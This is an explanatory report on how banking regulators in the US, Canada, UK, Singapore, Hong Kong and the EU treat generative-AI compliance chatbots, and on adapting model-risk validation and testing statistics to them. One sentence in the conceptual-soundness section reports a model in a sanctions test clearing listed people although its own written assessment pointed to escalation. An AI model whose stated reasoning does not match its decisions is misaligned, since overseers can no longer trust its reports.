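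The OCC regards some of the principles in SR 26-2 as potentially instructive for developing, validating and monitoring AI, but it does not simply extend the guidance to language models. A bank may adapt how much, how often and how independently it tests. Relevant considerations include how quickly the system changes, whether the same question can produce different answers, and how far the bank relies on a supplier that updates the model continuously. A yearly review, the minimum under SR 11-7, would be of little use for a chatbot whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

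The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is useful advice for alert review, because an agent could be right about 99.9% of the alerts it closes and still wrongly close the most important one of the year.

The compliance component deals mainly with whether a bank's use of AI is lawful, and much less with whether AI interprets the law correctly. The OCC recognises that AI can help a bank comply. It also warns that a system's complexity, opacity, speed and capacity to act can make it harder to work out how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or detect a breach. It suggests that banks consider compliance at every stage, from designing or buying a system to retiring it. The activities named at the start of the framework include payments, fraud detection and risk management, but not compliance work. The list is not exhaustive,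 so an examiner can still apply the framework to a compliance chatbot.

Almost everything in the framework is something a bank "may" or "could" do. This suits a technology that changes quickly, and the OCC plans regular updates. It also means two examiners could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

### Suppliers

Most banks do not build their own language models, so they rely on suppliers for much of their control over them. For conventional models, SR 26-2 recommends validating a supplier's product even if the supplier keeps its code, data or method secret. The bank should understand the model's design and development data as far as it can, then monitor the results. SR 11-7 also recommended that banks prepare for the loss of a supplier's model, but Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new guidance does not explicitly require such plans.

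Because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, the June 2023 interagency guidance on third-party relationships is more relevant. It applies to business arrangements between a bank and another company, whatever the technology, and covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Like SR 26-2, it is not binding, but it states that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

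For a compliance chatbot, planning means deciding which questions staff may ask it. Due diligence would include running the bank's own test questions and finding out where the supplier stores prompts. The contract could require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that the bank can repeat its tests. Monitoring would mean comparing new answers with old ones, and a termination plan would ensure that staff could still find the rules if the service closed.

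The 2023 guidance has a gap for shadow AI. When an employee uses a personal chatbot account, the supplier's arrangement is with the employee, so the bank does no due diligence and has no contract to negotiate. The bank has to rely on its own staff rules and network restrictions instead.

The OCC's November framework lists supplier risk under assurance, next to testing and audit. This makes sense because a supplier's promises are not evidence that a control works. The OCC also considers suppliers in its approach to privacy, since a bank may need to reconsider how it handles data whenever the provider or model changes.

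### What examiners ask

Federal examiners were asking about AI before the OCC published its framework. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) summarised a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners had begun raising it in routine examinations. They wanted to know:

- whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits
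- whether the bank could shut the system down
- whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards for governance and security
- what the bank would do if the AI failed

According to the report, the questions were meant only to help the agencies understand how banks use AI. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. By May 2025, regulators had told the GAO that they were already conducting some AI-focused examinations. The reported questions concern security and continuity more than accuracy, so a bank could answer all of them well without knowing how often its chatbot misstates a rule.

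State regulators have gone further than the federal guidance on models. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that the guide covers generative AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), but the largest banks have national charters, so the OCC supervises them.

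The state guide may matter most to institutions that the federal texts barely cover. A state bank with $5 billion in assets is usually too small for SR 26-2, and the November framework does not apply to it because the OCC does not supervise it. The guide also covers fintech companies, according to PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Many payment firms hold state licences and have no federal banking supervisor, so a state examiner may be the only one who asks how they use AI in compliance.

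By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes more concrete expectations for how banks and other financial firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. The federal standards of August differ in emphasis and steer examiners away from documentation. A state-chartered bank with both a state and a federal supervisor could therefore get questions about its AI records from the state supervisor but very few from the federal one.

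State attorneys general also want Congress to act, and warned in September that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

The federal agencies may yet produce joint guidance on generative AI. When they issued SR 26-2 in April, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They were still planning it in June and do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. The request would only gather comments, so any guidance based on them would come later. Until then, a national bank can consult the OCC's examiner framework, but a large state bank has only footnote 3 from its federal supervisor on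 how to control a generative system as a model.

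## Supervisory expectations outside the United States and in the card industry

A US bank has to devise its own controls for a chatbot that interprets rules, because SR 26-2 excludes such chatbots and the OCC's framework creates no requirements. Several authorities elsewhere cover them more directly. Canada's guideline will treat them as models from May 2027, and the largest UK banks should probably do so already. Singapore's new guidelines cover them as a form of AI. EU law places them in a low risk class and regulates the contract with the supplier more closely than the chatbot's answers. None of these authorities sets a minimum accuracy for those answers.

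The comparison below uses the example of a bank that buys a chatbot from a software company, which built it on another developer's language model. The chatbot searches rulebooks and answers staff questions, such as whether a payment needs strong customer authentication. Customers never see it and it cannot take any action, but compliance staff sometimes turn its answers into policy.

### Canada

*Guideline E-23* (2025) sets out the expectations of Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. The guideline takes effect for all of these institutions on 1 May 2027. It is not law, but OSFI uses it to supervise them.

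OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI methods, that "processes input data to generate results". A written answer is a result, so the chatbot is a model. According to the Canadian law firm DWW, the previous version of OSFI's guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. That version would have raised the same doubts as the US texts about whether the chatbot is a model.

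Firms told OSFI during the consultation that the new definition was too broad. In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, OSFI replied that it had kept the definition broad on purpose. Firms also asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI gave no general exemption and left each institution to rate the risk of its own uses. It added that the guideline's principles do not change with the type of algorithm.

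OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, expects a bank to identify any chatbot it uses, partly by surveying its own departments, and then to rate the chatbot's risk. If the risk is negligible, the bank can skip most of the procedure, but it must approve and track the exemption. Otherwise, the bank records the chatbot in its model inventory, with its version, approved uses, limitations and next review date. People independent of the developers review whether it works for its purpose. The bank must also monitor the chatbot and plan for its failure.

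A negligible rating would be hard to defend for this chatbot. OSFI's suggested factors include regulatory risk and effects on customers, and if the chatbot misreads a rule, the bank can breach it and customers can lose money. The rating also measures inherent risk, the risk before controls such as validation and monitoring. A bank can point out that the chatbot has little autonomy, but it should not lower the rating just because reviewers catch most of the errors. The OCC's illustrative tiers, by contrast, depend partly on how closely people oversee a system.

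Suppliers will probably cause the most difficulty. Firms asked for a grace period to validate a supplier's update after it went live, but OSFI did not grant one. A bank may instead have an exceptions policy that allows limited use of a model before validation is complete. Without one, a bank whose supplier replaced the underlying model overnight might have to switch off its chatbot until reviewers had tested the new version.

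OSFI also made no allowance for suppliers that refuse to share documentation. It expects each bank to obtain what it needs. In the example, the software company may not have that information, because another developer trained the language model. Firms asked OSFI about this arrangement, which they called fourth-party risk. OSFI replied that a review of a supplier's model should include the models that feed into it, and left the bank to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

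The guideline is also somewhat relevant to shadow AI. OSFI warned that a model may be riskier than its rating suggests if staff use it outside the production environment, the controlled setting where a bank runs approved systems. The warning was about models that run only once or occasionally, but a personal chatbot account has even fewer controls.

E-23 does not cover payment companies that are not banks. The Bank of Canada supervises them under a separate law, which requires them to manage operational risk but has no equivalent definition of a model.

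### The United Kingdom

The PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, has applied its *SS1/23* (2023) since 17 May 2024. As a supervisory statement, it sets expectations rather than binding rules. Its definition of a model begins with the same words as SR 11-7's but allows qualitative output, so the chatbot probably counts as a model.

The PRA applies its principles to models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology and whether or not a supplier built them. This includes a chatbot if compliance staff write policy from its answers. If employees use the chatbot only to find the right page of a rulebook, a bank has some basis for arguing that it is just a search tool.

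The bank should then record the chatbot in its inventory, classify its risk and have it independently validated. It should also name a senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole, whom the PRA can question if the bank never tested the chatbot.

Few firms have to follow the principles in the PRA's SS1/23. The PRA consulted on principles for all UK banks, but its final policy, *PS6/23* (2023), covers only those with approval to calculate capital requirements using their own models, which are mostly large banks. A small bank may use the same chatbot as a large one, with fewer specialists to check it, but does not have to follow SS1/23.

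The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists model risk among the areas where UK firms face the most uncertainty, because SS1/23 predates the widespread use of generative AI and does not address all of its risks. The PRA discussed the problem with 21 firms at two meetings for chief risk officers in October 2025, and much of the agenda covered what further guidance firms needed (PRA, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025).

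At a separate series of AI roundtables, most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance, according to a regulators' letter reproduced by regalert.today. Firms rarely ask for more rules, so their answer is weak evidence that existing rules are clear. The regulators nevertheless planned to build on SS1/23 during 2026 and to raise AI in the PRA's regular discussions with firms, Financial Institutions News reports.

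The PRA has since updated the statement. The Rulebook page for *SS1/23*, viewed as at 5 August 2026, directs readers to the Bank of England's website for the latest version. A bank should check its classification of the chatbot against that version, not the 2023 text.

The FCA regulates how firms treat customers and is the main supervisor of UK payment firms. It has no separate definition of an AI system and has not written a rulebook for AI. Addleshaw Goddard describes the FCA's plan as guidance on good and poor practice instead of new rules, and the FCA published examples of both in October 2026. Firms that use AI are bound by their ordinary duties. Banks must have adequate policies and procedures for complying with the rules, and payment firms must have sound governance and internal controls.

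Those duties apply to the chatbot even though they don't refer to it. If a wrong answer from the chatbot led a payment firm to refuse valid reimbursement claims, the FCA could act on the refusals and on the weak controls behind them. But the FCA's rules don't specify how many test questions the firm should ask the chatbot before giving it to staff.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the guidelines cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. They therefore apply to a payment company's use of a chatbot.

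MAS writes about AI rather than models, so its guidance applies whether the output is a number or a paragraph. This avoids the main difficulty in the US texts, but it does not settle what a firm should count. ASIFMA (2026), a lobby group for financial firms in Asia, complained that the draft used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. It asked MAS to adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, which OSFI also uses.

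If a bank runs five assistants on one language model, a register of models would have one entry and a register of use cases would have five. The model register makes it easier to see that all five assistants could misread something in the same way, while the use-case register makes it easier to see that one of them drafts policy. A bank that wants both benefits needs to link the two registers.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert describes Sections 3 and 4 as covering oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 as covering life-cycle controls and capability. For the first stage, a bank would need to decide who is responsible for the chatbot and how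 to assess its risk. The expectations for controlling it from development through daily use would apply a year later, although a bank could test it sooner.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists proportionality and clear accountability among the main expectations. Proportionality means that how much a bank must do depends on the risk. A bank could reasonably do less for a chatbot that finds passages than for one whose answers become policy, but it would have to justify the difference.

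Firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). In *Singapore*, a briefing on the 2025 draft guidelines, the law firm Bird & Bird expected many firms to extend their existing frameworks for model risk, outsourcing and technology rather than replace them.

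Breaching the guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's record of following them when it assesses the firm's risk. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two handbooks from March 2026 that give banks more detail: a MAS toolkit with case studies from financial firms, and a handbook from the local banking association on guardrails for generative AI. Tan notes that MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need on agents. Additional expectations could then apply to a chatbot that gained the power to close alerts.

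### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's regulators have published a lot about generative AI in banks, but an internal chatbot still falls under older, more general principles. The most detailed text, the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a circular that covers customer-facing applications. The HKMA expects banks to validate the models used in these applications and, in the early stages, to keep a person in control of decisions so that outputs are accurate and not misleading. Customers should be able to opt out where practicable, or at least ask for a review.

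The staff chatbot is not customer-facing, so these expectations do not apply to it directly. However, if a Hong Kong bank had a tool like BBVA's but let branch staff read its answers aloud to customers without a lawyer's review, the customers would still be getting the chatbot's answers. A cautious bank would apply the 2024 circular in that case.

The HKMA also defines hallucination more broadly than most, to include both false output and output that is incomplete or lacks important information. An answer that omits the limit on repeated small payments would therefore count, and a bank that adopted this definition would have to test for omissions as well as invented articles.

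For internal uses of generative AI, a footnote in the same circular refers banks to the HKMA's high-level principles on AI of November 2019 and confirms that they cover generative AI. Under those principles, the board is accountable for AI, and banks should validate it before use, monitor it and oversee suppliers. The principles predate ChatGPT by three years, so they contain nothing specific to generated text, such as how to check whether a citation supports a claim. Like the HKMA's circulars, they are supervisory guidance, not legislation.

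Later circulars mostly encourage adoption. HKMA (2024), a letter to banks about a research paper on generative AI, lists inaccurate information among the risks and suggests testing systems in the HKMA's sandbox, a controlled environment for trials. HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025) announced the report on the first trials. In March 2026, HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) went to banks as well as securities firms, insurers, pension trustees and companies licensed to issue stored value, such as prepaid cards and electronic wallets.

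HKMA's *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) has a similar purpose for money-laundering controls. A sandbox lets a bank find errors before staff rely on a tool, but joining is voluntary, and a successful trial does not mean approval of every later version.

A bank's securities business may also be subject to a circular on language models from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the circular treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses. Those uses don't include answering staff questions about rules, so the bank can scale its controls there to the consequences of an error.

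### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law and applies in stages. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition plainly includes generative AI chatbots, but the Act's duties depend mostly on what a system is for.

The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. It requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI and leaves the rest largely unregulated. In finance, the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Interpreting rules for staff is not on the list, so the chatbot is not high-risk. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk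 duties, originally due in August 2026, therefore does not affect it.

This could change if loan officers began asking the chatbot whether a particular applicant was creditworthy, because assessing creditworthiness is on the list. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, which are much heavier than those of a user. A bank can reduce this risk by blocking questions about individual customers.

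Two lighter duties in the EU AI Act are relevant to the chatbot. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required companies to take measures to give staff who use AI a sufficient understanding of it. The Commission has proposed softening this duty, so a bank should check the current wording. Article 50 requires systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. A label on the chatbot's page would meet this requirement. Neither duty requires the bank to measure how often the chatbot misstates a rule.

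In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the EU AI Act with existing banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The comparison focused on credit scoring, where banks must satisfy both sets of rules. There is little overlap for an internal chatbot because the Act imposes so few requirements on it. The duty to get interpretations right comes from banking and payments law, which requires firms to have sound governance and internal controls but does not specify how to test a language model.

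The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on technology risk in finance, affects this chatbot more. It has applied to banks and payment firms since 17 January 2025 and covers digital services from outside suppliers, whether or not those services involve AI. A bank must enter the chatbot contract in a register that its supervisor can request. The contract must describe the service, state where the supplier processes data and give the bank rights to terminate.

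The duties are stricter if the chatbot supports a "critical or important function". DORA's definition of that term includes functions whose defective performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial services law. Interpreting rules fits that description better than most office tasks do.

Whether the chatbot supports the function to that degree depends on how the bank uses it. If lawyers read the regulation themselves and use the chatbot to save time, a defective answer should not materially impair compliance. If the bank has cut its legal team and writes policies from the chatbot's answers, it would hardly be able to argue that the service is unimportant. It would then need performance targets in the contract, wider audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. DORA does not set an accuracy standard, so the bank could use the performance targets to set its own.

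DORA's incident rules are less useful here because they cover events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm its data or services. A wrong limit from a chatbot that is working normally is not such an event, so the bank would usually have nothing to report under DORA, even if the error had reached its policies.

### AI in card-security assessments

The PCI Security Standards Council is an industry body founded by the major card networks. Its Data Security Standard sets out how companies must protect card data, and the networks enforce it through contracts. Many companies have to hire a qualified assessor, who reads policies, interviews staff, examines systems and reports whether each requirement is in place. These assessments are one of the few kinds of compliance judgement with their own guidance on AI.

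*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2025) allows assessors to use AI for tasks such as reviewing documents, preparing work papers and drafting reports. AI must not replace the assessor, who has to check its output and make the final decision on compliance. Assessors must tell clients how they use AI and get their agreement. Assessors and their companies remain responsible for the report, including any mistakes made by the AI. The guidance does not change the security standard.

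Suppose an AI tool reads a retailer's 80-page security policy and reports that the policy requires staff to change compromised passwords immediately. The assessor can put that finding in a draft but has to confirm it in the policy before marking the requirement as met. The assessor also has to check that staff follow the policy, which the document cannot show.

Disclosure also lets the retailer check whether the assessor uses the same language model that drafted the retailer's policy. If so, the policy and the assessment could contain the same misreading of the security standard.

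The guidance does not cover the bank's staff chatbot, because the bank is not acting as an assessor. The security standard may still apply. If an employee pastes a customer's full card number into a prompt, the bank has to protect that prompt as it protects other card data. Blocking card numbers before they reach the chatbot is much simpler.

### The same chatbot under every regime

The last column gives a reading of each text, since none of the authorities has published a ruling on this exact tool.

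| Authority or law | Instrument and force | What it covers | Applies from | Result for the staff chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, PRA | SS1/23, supervisory expectations | Models with quantitative or qualitative output, at banks with approved internal capital models | 17 May 2024 | Probably a model, so the bank lists, classifies and independently validates it |
| UK, FCA | Existing binding rules, plus examples of practice | No separate definition of AI | Already in force; examples from October 2026 | General duties on governance and controls |
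| EU, AI Act | Binding law | Machine-based systems that infer how to generate outputs | In stages from February 2025 | Not high-risk; staff understanding and a label |
| EU, DORA | Binding law | Digital services from suppliers | 17 January 2025 | Contract register and terms; more if it supports an important function |
| Canada, OSFI | Guideline E-23, supervisory expectations | Anything that applies assumptions or statistical techniques to turn data into results | 1 May 2027 | A model, with review and monitoring unless the risk is negligible |
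| Singapore, MAS | Guidelines, supervisory expectations | All forms of AI | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | Oversight first, then life-cycle controls, in proportion to risk |
| Hong Kong, HKMA | 2019 principles and later circulars, supervisory guidance | AI, including generative AI | November 2019 | High-level principles; the 2024 consumer circular does not apply |
| Card industry, PCI council | Guidance for assessors | AI used in card-security assessments | 2025 | Outside, but the security standard applies if card data enters a prompt |

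The FCA and the EU rely almost entirely on general governance duties to cover the accuracy of answers from a bank's chatbot. Hong Kong does much the same but adds a short list of AI principles. Canada, Singapore and the PRA also set out a procedure that requires the bank to know that the chatbot exists and decide how closely to check it. A bank could follow every step of that procedure and still test the chatbot only with easy questions.

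The gaps are larger for payment firms. SS1/23 and E-23 do not cover firms that only provide payment services, though DORA and the Singapore guidelines do. A payment company in London could therefore give its staff the same chatbot as a large bank, and no regulator would expect the payment company to validate it as a model.

An international bank will probably find it easiest to follow the Canadian procedure everywhere, since it is detailed and a chatbot that passes it should satisfy most of the other authorities' expectations on governance. The bank will still need separate test questions for each country's rules, because a chatbot that answers questions on Canadian rules well may confuse the British and European versions of the same payments regulation.

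## Whether model risk methods work on text generators

Bankers developed model risk management for models that produce numbers, so a bank that wants to validate a chatbot has to adapt the methods. Most of the methods have a workable version for text. The adapted tests can show that wrong answers are uncommon, but only if experts mark the answers to hundreds of questions, and the tests reveal little about why a language model answers as it does.

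Staff at financial firms have published several proposals for adapting the methods. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Wells Fargo, lists tests for each part of SR 11-7 but reports no results. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Citigroup, proposes controls to fit alongside SR 26-2, but the team did not test them.

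Only Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) ran an experiment, which they report in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They work at BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, and they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, the same prompts many times. The two tasks were classifying a borrower and naming the best music album, so the results show how the method works but not how well a model handles compliance.

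### Stated purpose and inventory

A bank's records might state that a credit model estimates the chance that a mortgage applicant will default within a year. Such a model takes some effort to misuse because it accepts only certain inputs and returns only one kind of result. A chatbot accepts any question, so an employee can ask one that the bank approved for finding passages in rulebooks to draft a suspicious activity report.

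Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose restricting the software to the approved task, training users before they get access, and recording some or all conversations to detect misuse. The restriction is easy to build for a tool with a single button that summarises a document, but much harder when users can type free text, because a permitted question about a rule and a prohibited one about a customer may differ only by a name.

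Wang and colleagues would settle the purpose before any testing. A use must meet four conditions:

- The system has no independent authority over outcomes.
- An approved policy, procedure or review process stands behind its output.
- The bank can limit its role.
- The bank can oversee it.

A system that fails any of these conditions cannot be used, however well it performs in tests. An agent that closes alerts by itself would fail the first. The compliance chatbot is a harder case because the condition on limited roles rules out "open-ended reasoning, interpretation, recommendation, or decision justification". Read strictly, this would prohibit a chatbot that interprets rules. But Wang and colleagues elsewhere require human approval for compliance interpretation, which implies that they allow AI to do it.

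They then rate each permitted use by how close its output is to a decision and how much harm an error could do. The higher of the two ratings applies, and two high ratings make the use critical. Their examples show how much judgement this takes. They rate interpreting monitoring alerts as medium risk in one table and summarising them as high risk in another, although interpretation leaves more room for error.

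Deciding what to list in the inventory is a different problem. A credit model is a formula with a version number, but a chatbot's answer depends on the language model, the standing instructions, the document store, the search software and the settings. A change to any of these can change the answer, so an inventory entry that gives only the supplier's product name would miss most of the changes that matter. Paul Merrison of the software company Tetrate discusses this in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post on the blog of FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial firms. He argues that banks now have to define the boundary of "the model" themselves, in contracts, board reports and validation documents.

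Banks can also keep a tool out of the inventory by not calling it a model. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks skipped validation for Microsoft Copilot and similar tools by classifying them as productivity tools. That is reasonable when people use the tool to tidy up emails, but they can also use it to get an explanation of a payment rule.

### Conceptual soundness

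Validators check a credit model's conceptual soundness by examining whether its design and assumptions suit its purpose. For example, they can confirm that more debt raises the predicted chance of default and that the data includes a recession. A language model, by contrast, has billions of parameters, none of which corresponds to a particular rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to check the quality of a general-purpose model's training data.

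Validators can try to explain an individual answer by tracing each statement to a source passage, or by using established tools that estimate how much each word in the prompt contributed. But these tools need a lot of computing power when the input is text, and the contribution of a single word seldom explains a legal conclusion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider a model's behaviour as a whole much harder to explain, a problem that may require a new idea of what an explanation is.

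Instead, validators mostly review the system around the language model. They read the published research on the chosen model, examine the prompt and settings, and check that the documents are short enough for the model to process at once. They also compare the system with a simpler alternative, such as a search tool that displays the original passages. This comparison is especially useful in compliance because the search tool cannot invent an article of a regulation. If staff answer questions just as accurately with the search tool, the bank has little reason to accept the additional risk of generated text.

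Wang and colleagues add a check before the model writes anything. The tool should run only if the documents are approved, relevant and specific enough for the request. For a question about a €40 online payment, the bank would confirm that the document store holds the regulation currently in force in the right jurisdiction. This would prevent many errors caused by using the wrong law or the wrong version of it, but it would not prevent omissions.

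Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, suggests a way around the problem of explanation in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). The model would write out its reasoning or work through a series of prompts, so that staff could see where an answer went wrong and fix it. This should help with debugging, but the written reasoning may not match the decision. In Huyut's sanctions test, one model cleared listed people even though its own assessment should have led it to escalate them.

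### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with what happened, such as whether borrowers defaulted. For a chatbot, someone who knows the rules has to grade the answers.

For systems that use retrieval, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest scoring how many statements the retrieved passages support, how well the answer fits the question, and whether the passages contained enough information without too much irrelevant material. Wang and colleagues also measure whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it, and whether the answer leaves out anything material, which the other measures would not catch. Neither paper sets a pass mark, so a bank has to decide how many wrong answers it can tolerate.

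Having experts mark answers is expensive. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automated checks for hallucination. The first uses a second model to test whether an answer contradicts its source. The second generates the answer several times and treats disagreement among the versions as a warning sign. The third has a language model write questions about the key facts in an answer, answer them separately and compare the results.

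All three checks can miss errors. A chatbot that gives the wrong limit every time will pass the consistency check, and an answer that omits an exception may not contradict the source. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore want people to mark a sample of answers as well, to measure how often the automated checks are wrong.

They also recommend robustness tests, in which validators make small changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding a spelling mistake or reordering the retrieved passages. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's borrower experiment shows why these tests are needed. The borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 towards debts and had missed no payments. Debt payments were 40% of income, which was medium risk under the rules in the prompt. The researchers tried five wordings of the task at three temperatures, with 100 runs each.

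The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Telling the model to review the ratio did not reliably help, and some alternative wordings made its answers worse. With one wording, the model began some replies with "High risk" and then corrected the classification to medium. It was right every time with that wording if the bank counts the whole reply, but those replies are errors if the bank counts only the first classification. The error rate therefore depends partly on how the bank uses the text, since software that reads only the first line would act on the wrong classification.

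The experiment probably overstates the variation a bank would see. The lowest temperature was 0.8, whereas a compliance system would normally run at or near zero, and the model was not one of Google's strongest.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino also show how to combine the answers with their costs:

expected loss = sum of (share of runs giving each answer × cost of that answer).

Suppose a bank asks its chatbot 100 times whether a certain payment needs authentication. The chatbot is right 96 times, too strict three times at a cost of €1 each, and too lenient once at a cost of €100. The expected loss is 0.03 × €1 + 0.01 × €100 = €1.03 per answer, and almost all of it comes from the one answer that was too lenient. In practice the bank would struggle to estimate the €100, because the cost of a misread rule depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Similarly, the trade press article *As LLMs spread, quants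 confront ‘lexical risk’* (Mannix, 2026) reports that users find the uncertainty in generative models hard to measure.

### How many questions a test needs

Asking a chatbot the same question 100 times shows how consistently it answers that question. A bank needs to ask many different questions to find out how often the chatbot is wrong in general.

Suppose a bank draws n questions at random from those its staff ask, and experts find no errors in the answers. If the true error rate is p and the results are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

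(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean answers, the error rate could still be 3%. The bank needs about 300 clean answers to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If it finds any errors, it needs more:

| Errors found | Questions needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
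|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 120 | 630 | 6,300 |

Good chatbots will often fail the 300-question test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly. A bank should therefore plan a larger test that allows for a few errors.

Many systems probably can't achieve an error rate below 1%. GPT-5.5 got about 11% of the AI Act questions at least partly wrong. The purpose of testing such a system is to measure its error rate, which 300 questions would do to within about 3.5 percentage points.

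The 3/n bound also assumes that the results are independent. If testers write ten versions of a question about each of 30 rules, and the chatbot gets either all ten versions right or all ten wrong for each rule, the 300 questions give only 30 independent results. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 10%.

Unrepresentative questions can make the figure meaningless. Imagine that 90% of the questions staff ask are routine, and that the testers use only routine ones. A clean test of 300 questions limits the error rate on routine questions to 1%, but the chatbot might get 30% of the hard questions wrong. The overall rate could then be as high as

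0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

Drawing questions from the chatbot's own records solves this problem, but a new chatbot has no records, and users' questions will change as they learn what it can do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to group texts by meaning and then sampling from every group. This makes the sample more representative, but a bank that wants to show an error rate below 1% in each of five areas of law needs about 300 clean answers for each, or 1,500 in total.

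Marking errors also distort the measured error rate. If markers notice only half of the wrong answers, finding no errors in 300 answers shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. If markers wrongly reject one correct answer in 100, a chatbot that answers all 300 questions correctly will appear to make about three errors.

Testers often leave out questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a particular customer was grossly negligent. If these make up 5% of what staff ask, the bank has no evidence about how the chatbot handles them, and in the worst case the overall error rate could be almost 6%. A better test for these questions might check whether the chatbot says that the answer is uncertain and refers the employee to a lawyer.

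### Monitoring and supplier validation

A credit model stays the same until the bank changes it, so monitoring mainly tracks changes in borrowers and the economy. But a chatbot's supplier can change the model, and Merrison mentions suppliers that do this every week without telling customers. The 300 answers used to estimate the original error rate came from the old version, so they are not direct evidence about the new one.

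Repeating the whole test after every weekly update would require 15,600 marked answers a year. A bank can instead rerun a smaller set of questions that the old version answered correctly. If an update makes 3% of previously correct answers wrong, rerunning 100 of these questions has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. Software can pick out the answers that have changed, so experts need to read only those. The bank should also replace some of the questions regularly, because if developers keep fixing failures on the same 100, the score will improve more than the chatbot's answers to other questions.

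Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure change by running the same prompt many times before and after an update. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If the chatbot answered "no" in 97 of 100 runs before the update and in 85 afterwards, and "yes" in the rest, the distance is

½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12.

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answers in common. It measures how much the answers changed but not whether they improved.

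Controls also need retesting. In the album experiment, at the highest temperature, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% of 50 runs. This fell to 4% after an initial message stating that the user disliked the album. When the researchers put the same statement in the same prompt as the question, the album did not appear in any of 300 runs, although that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. An instruction such as "do not advise on individual customers" may therefore work better in one part of a prompt than another, and a bank should test it again after moving it.

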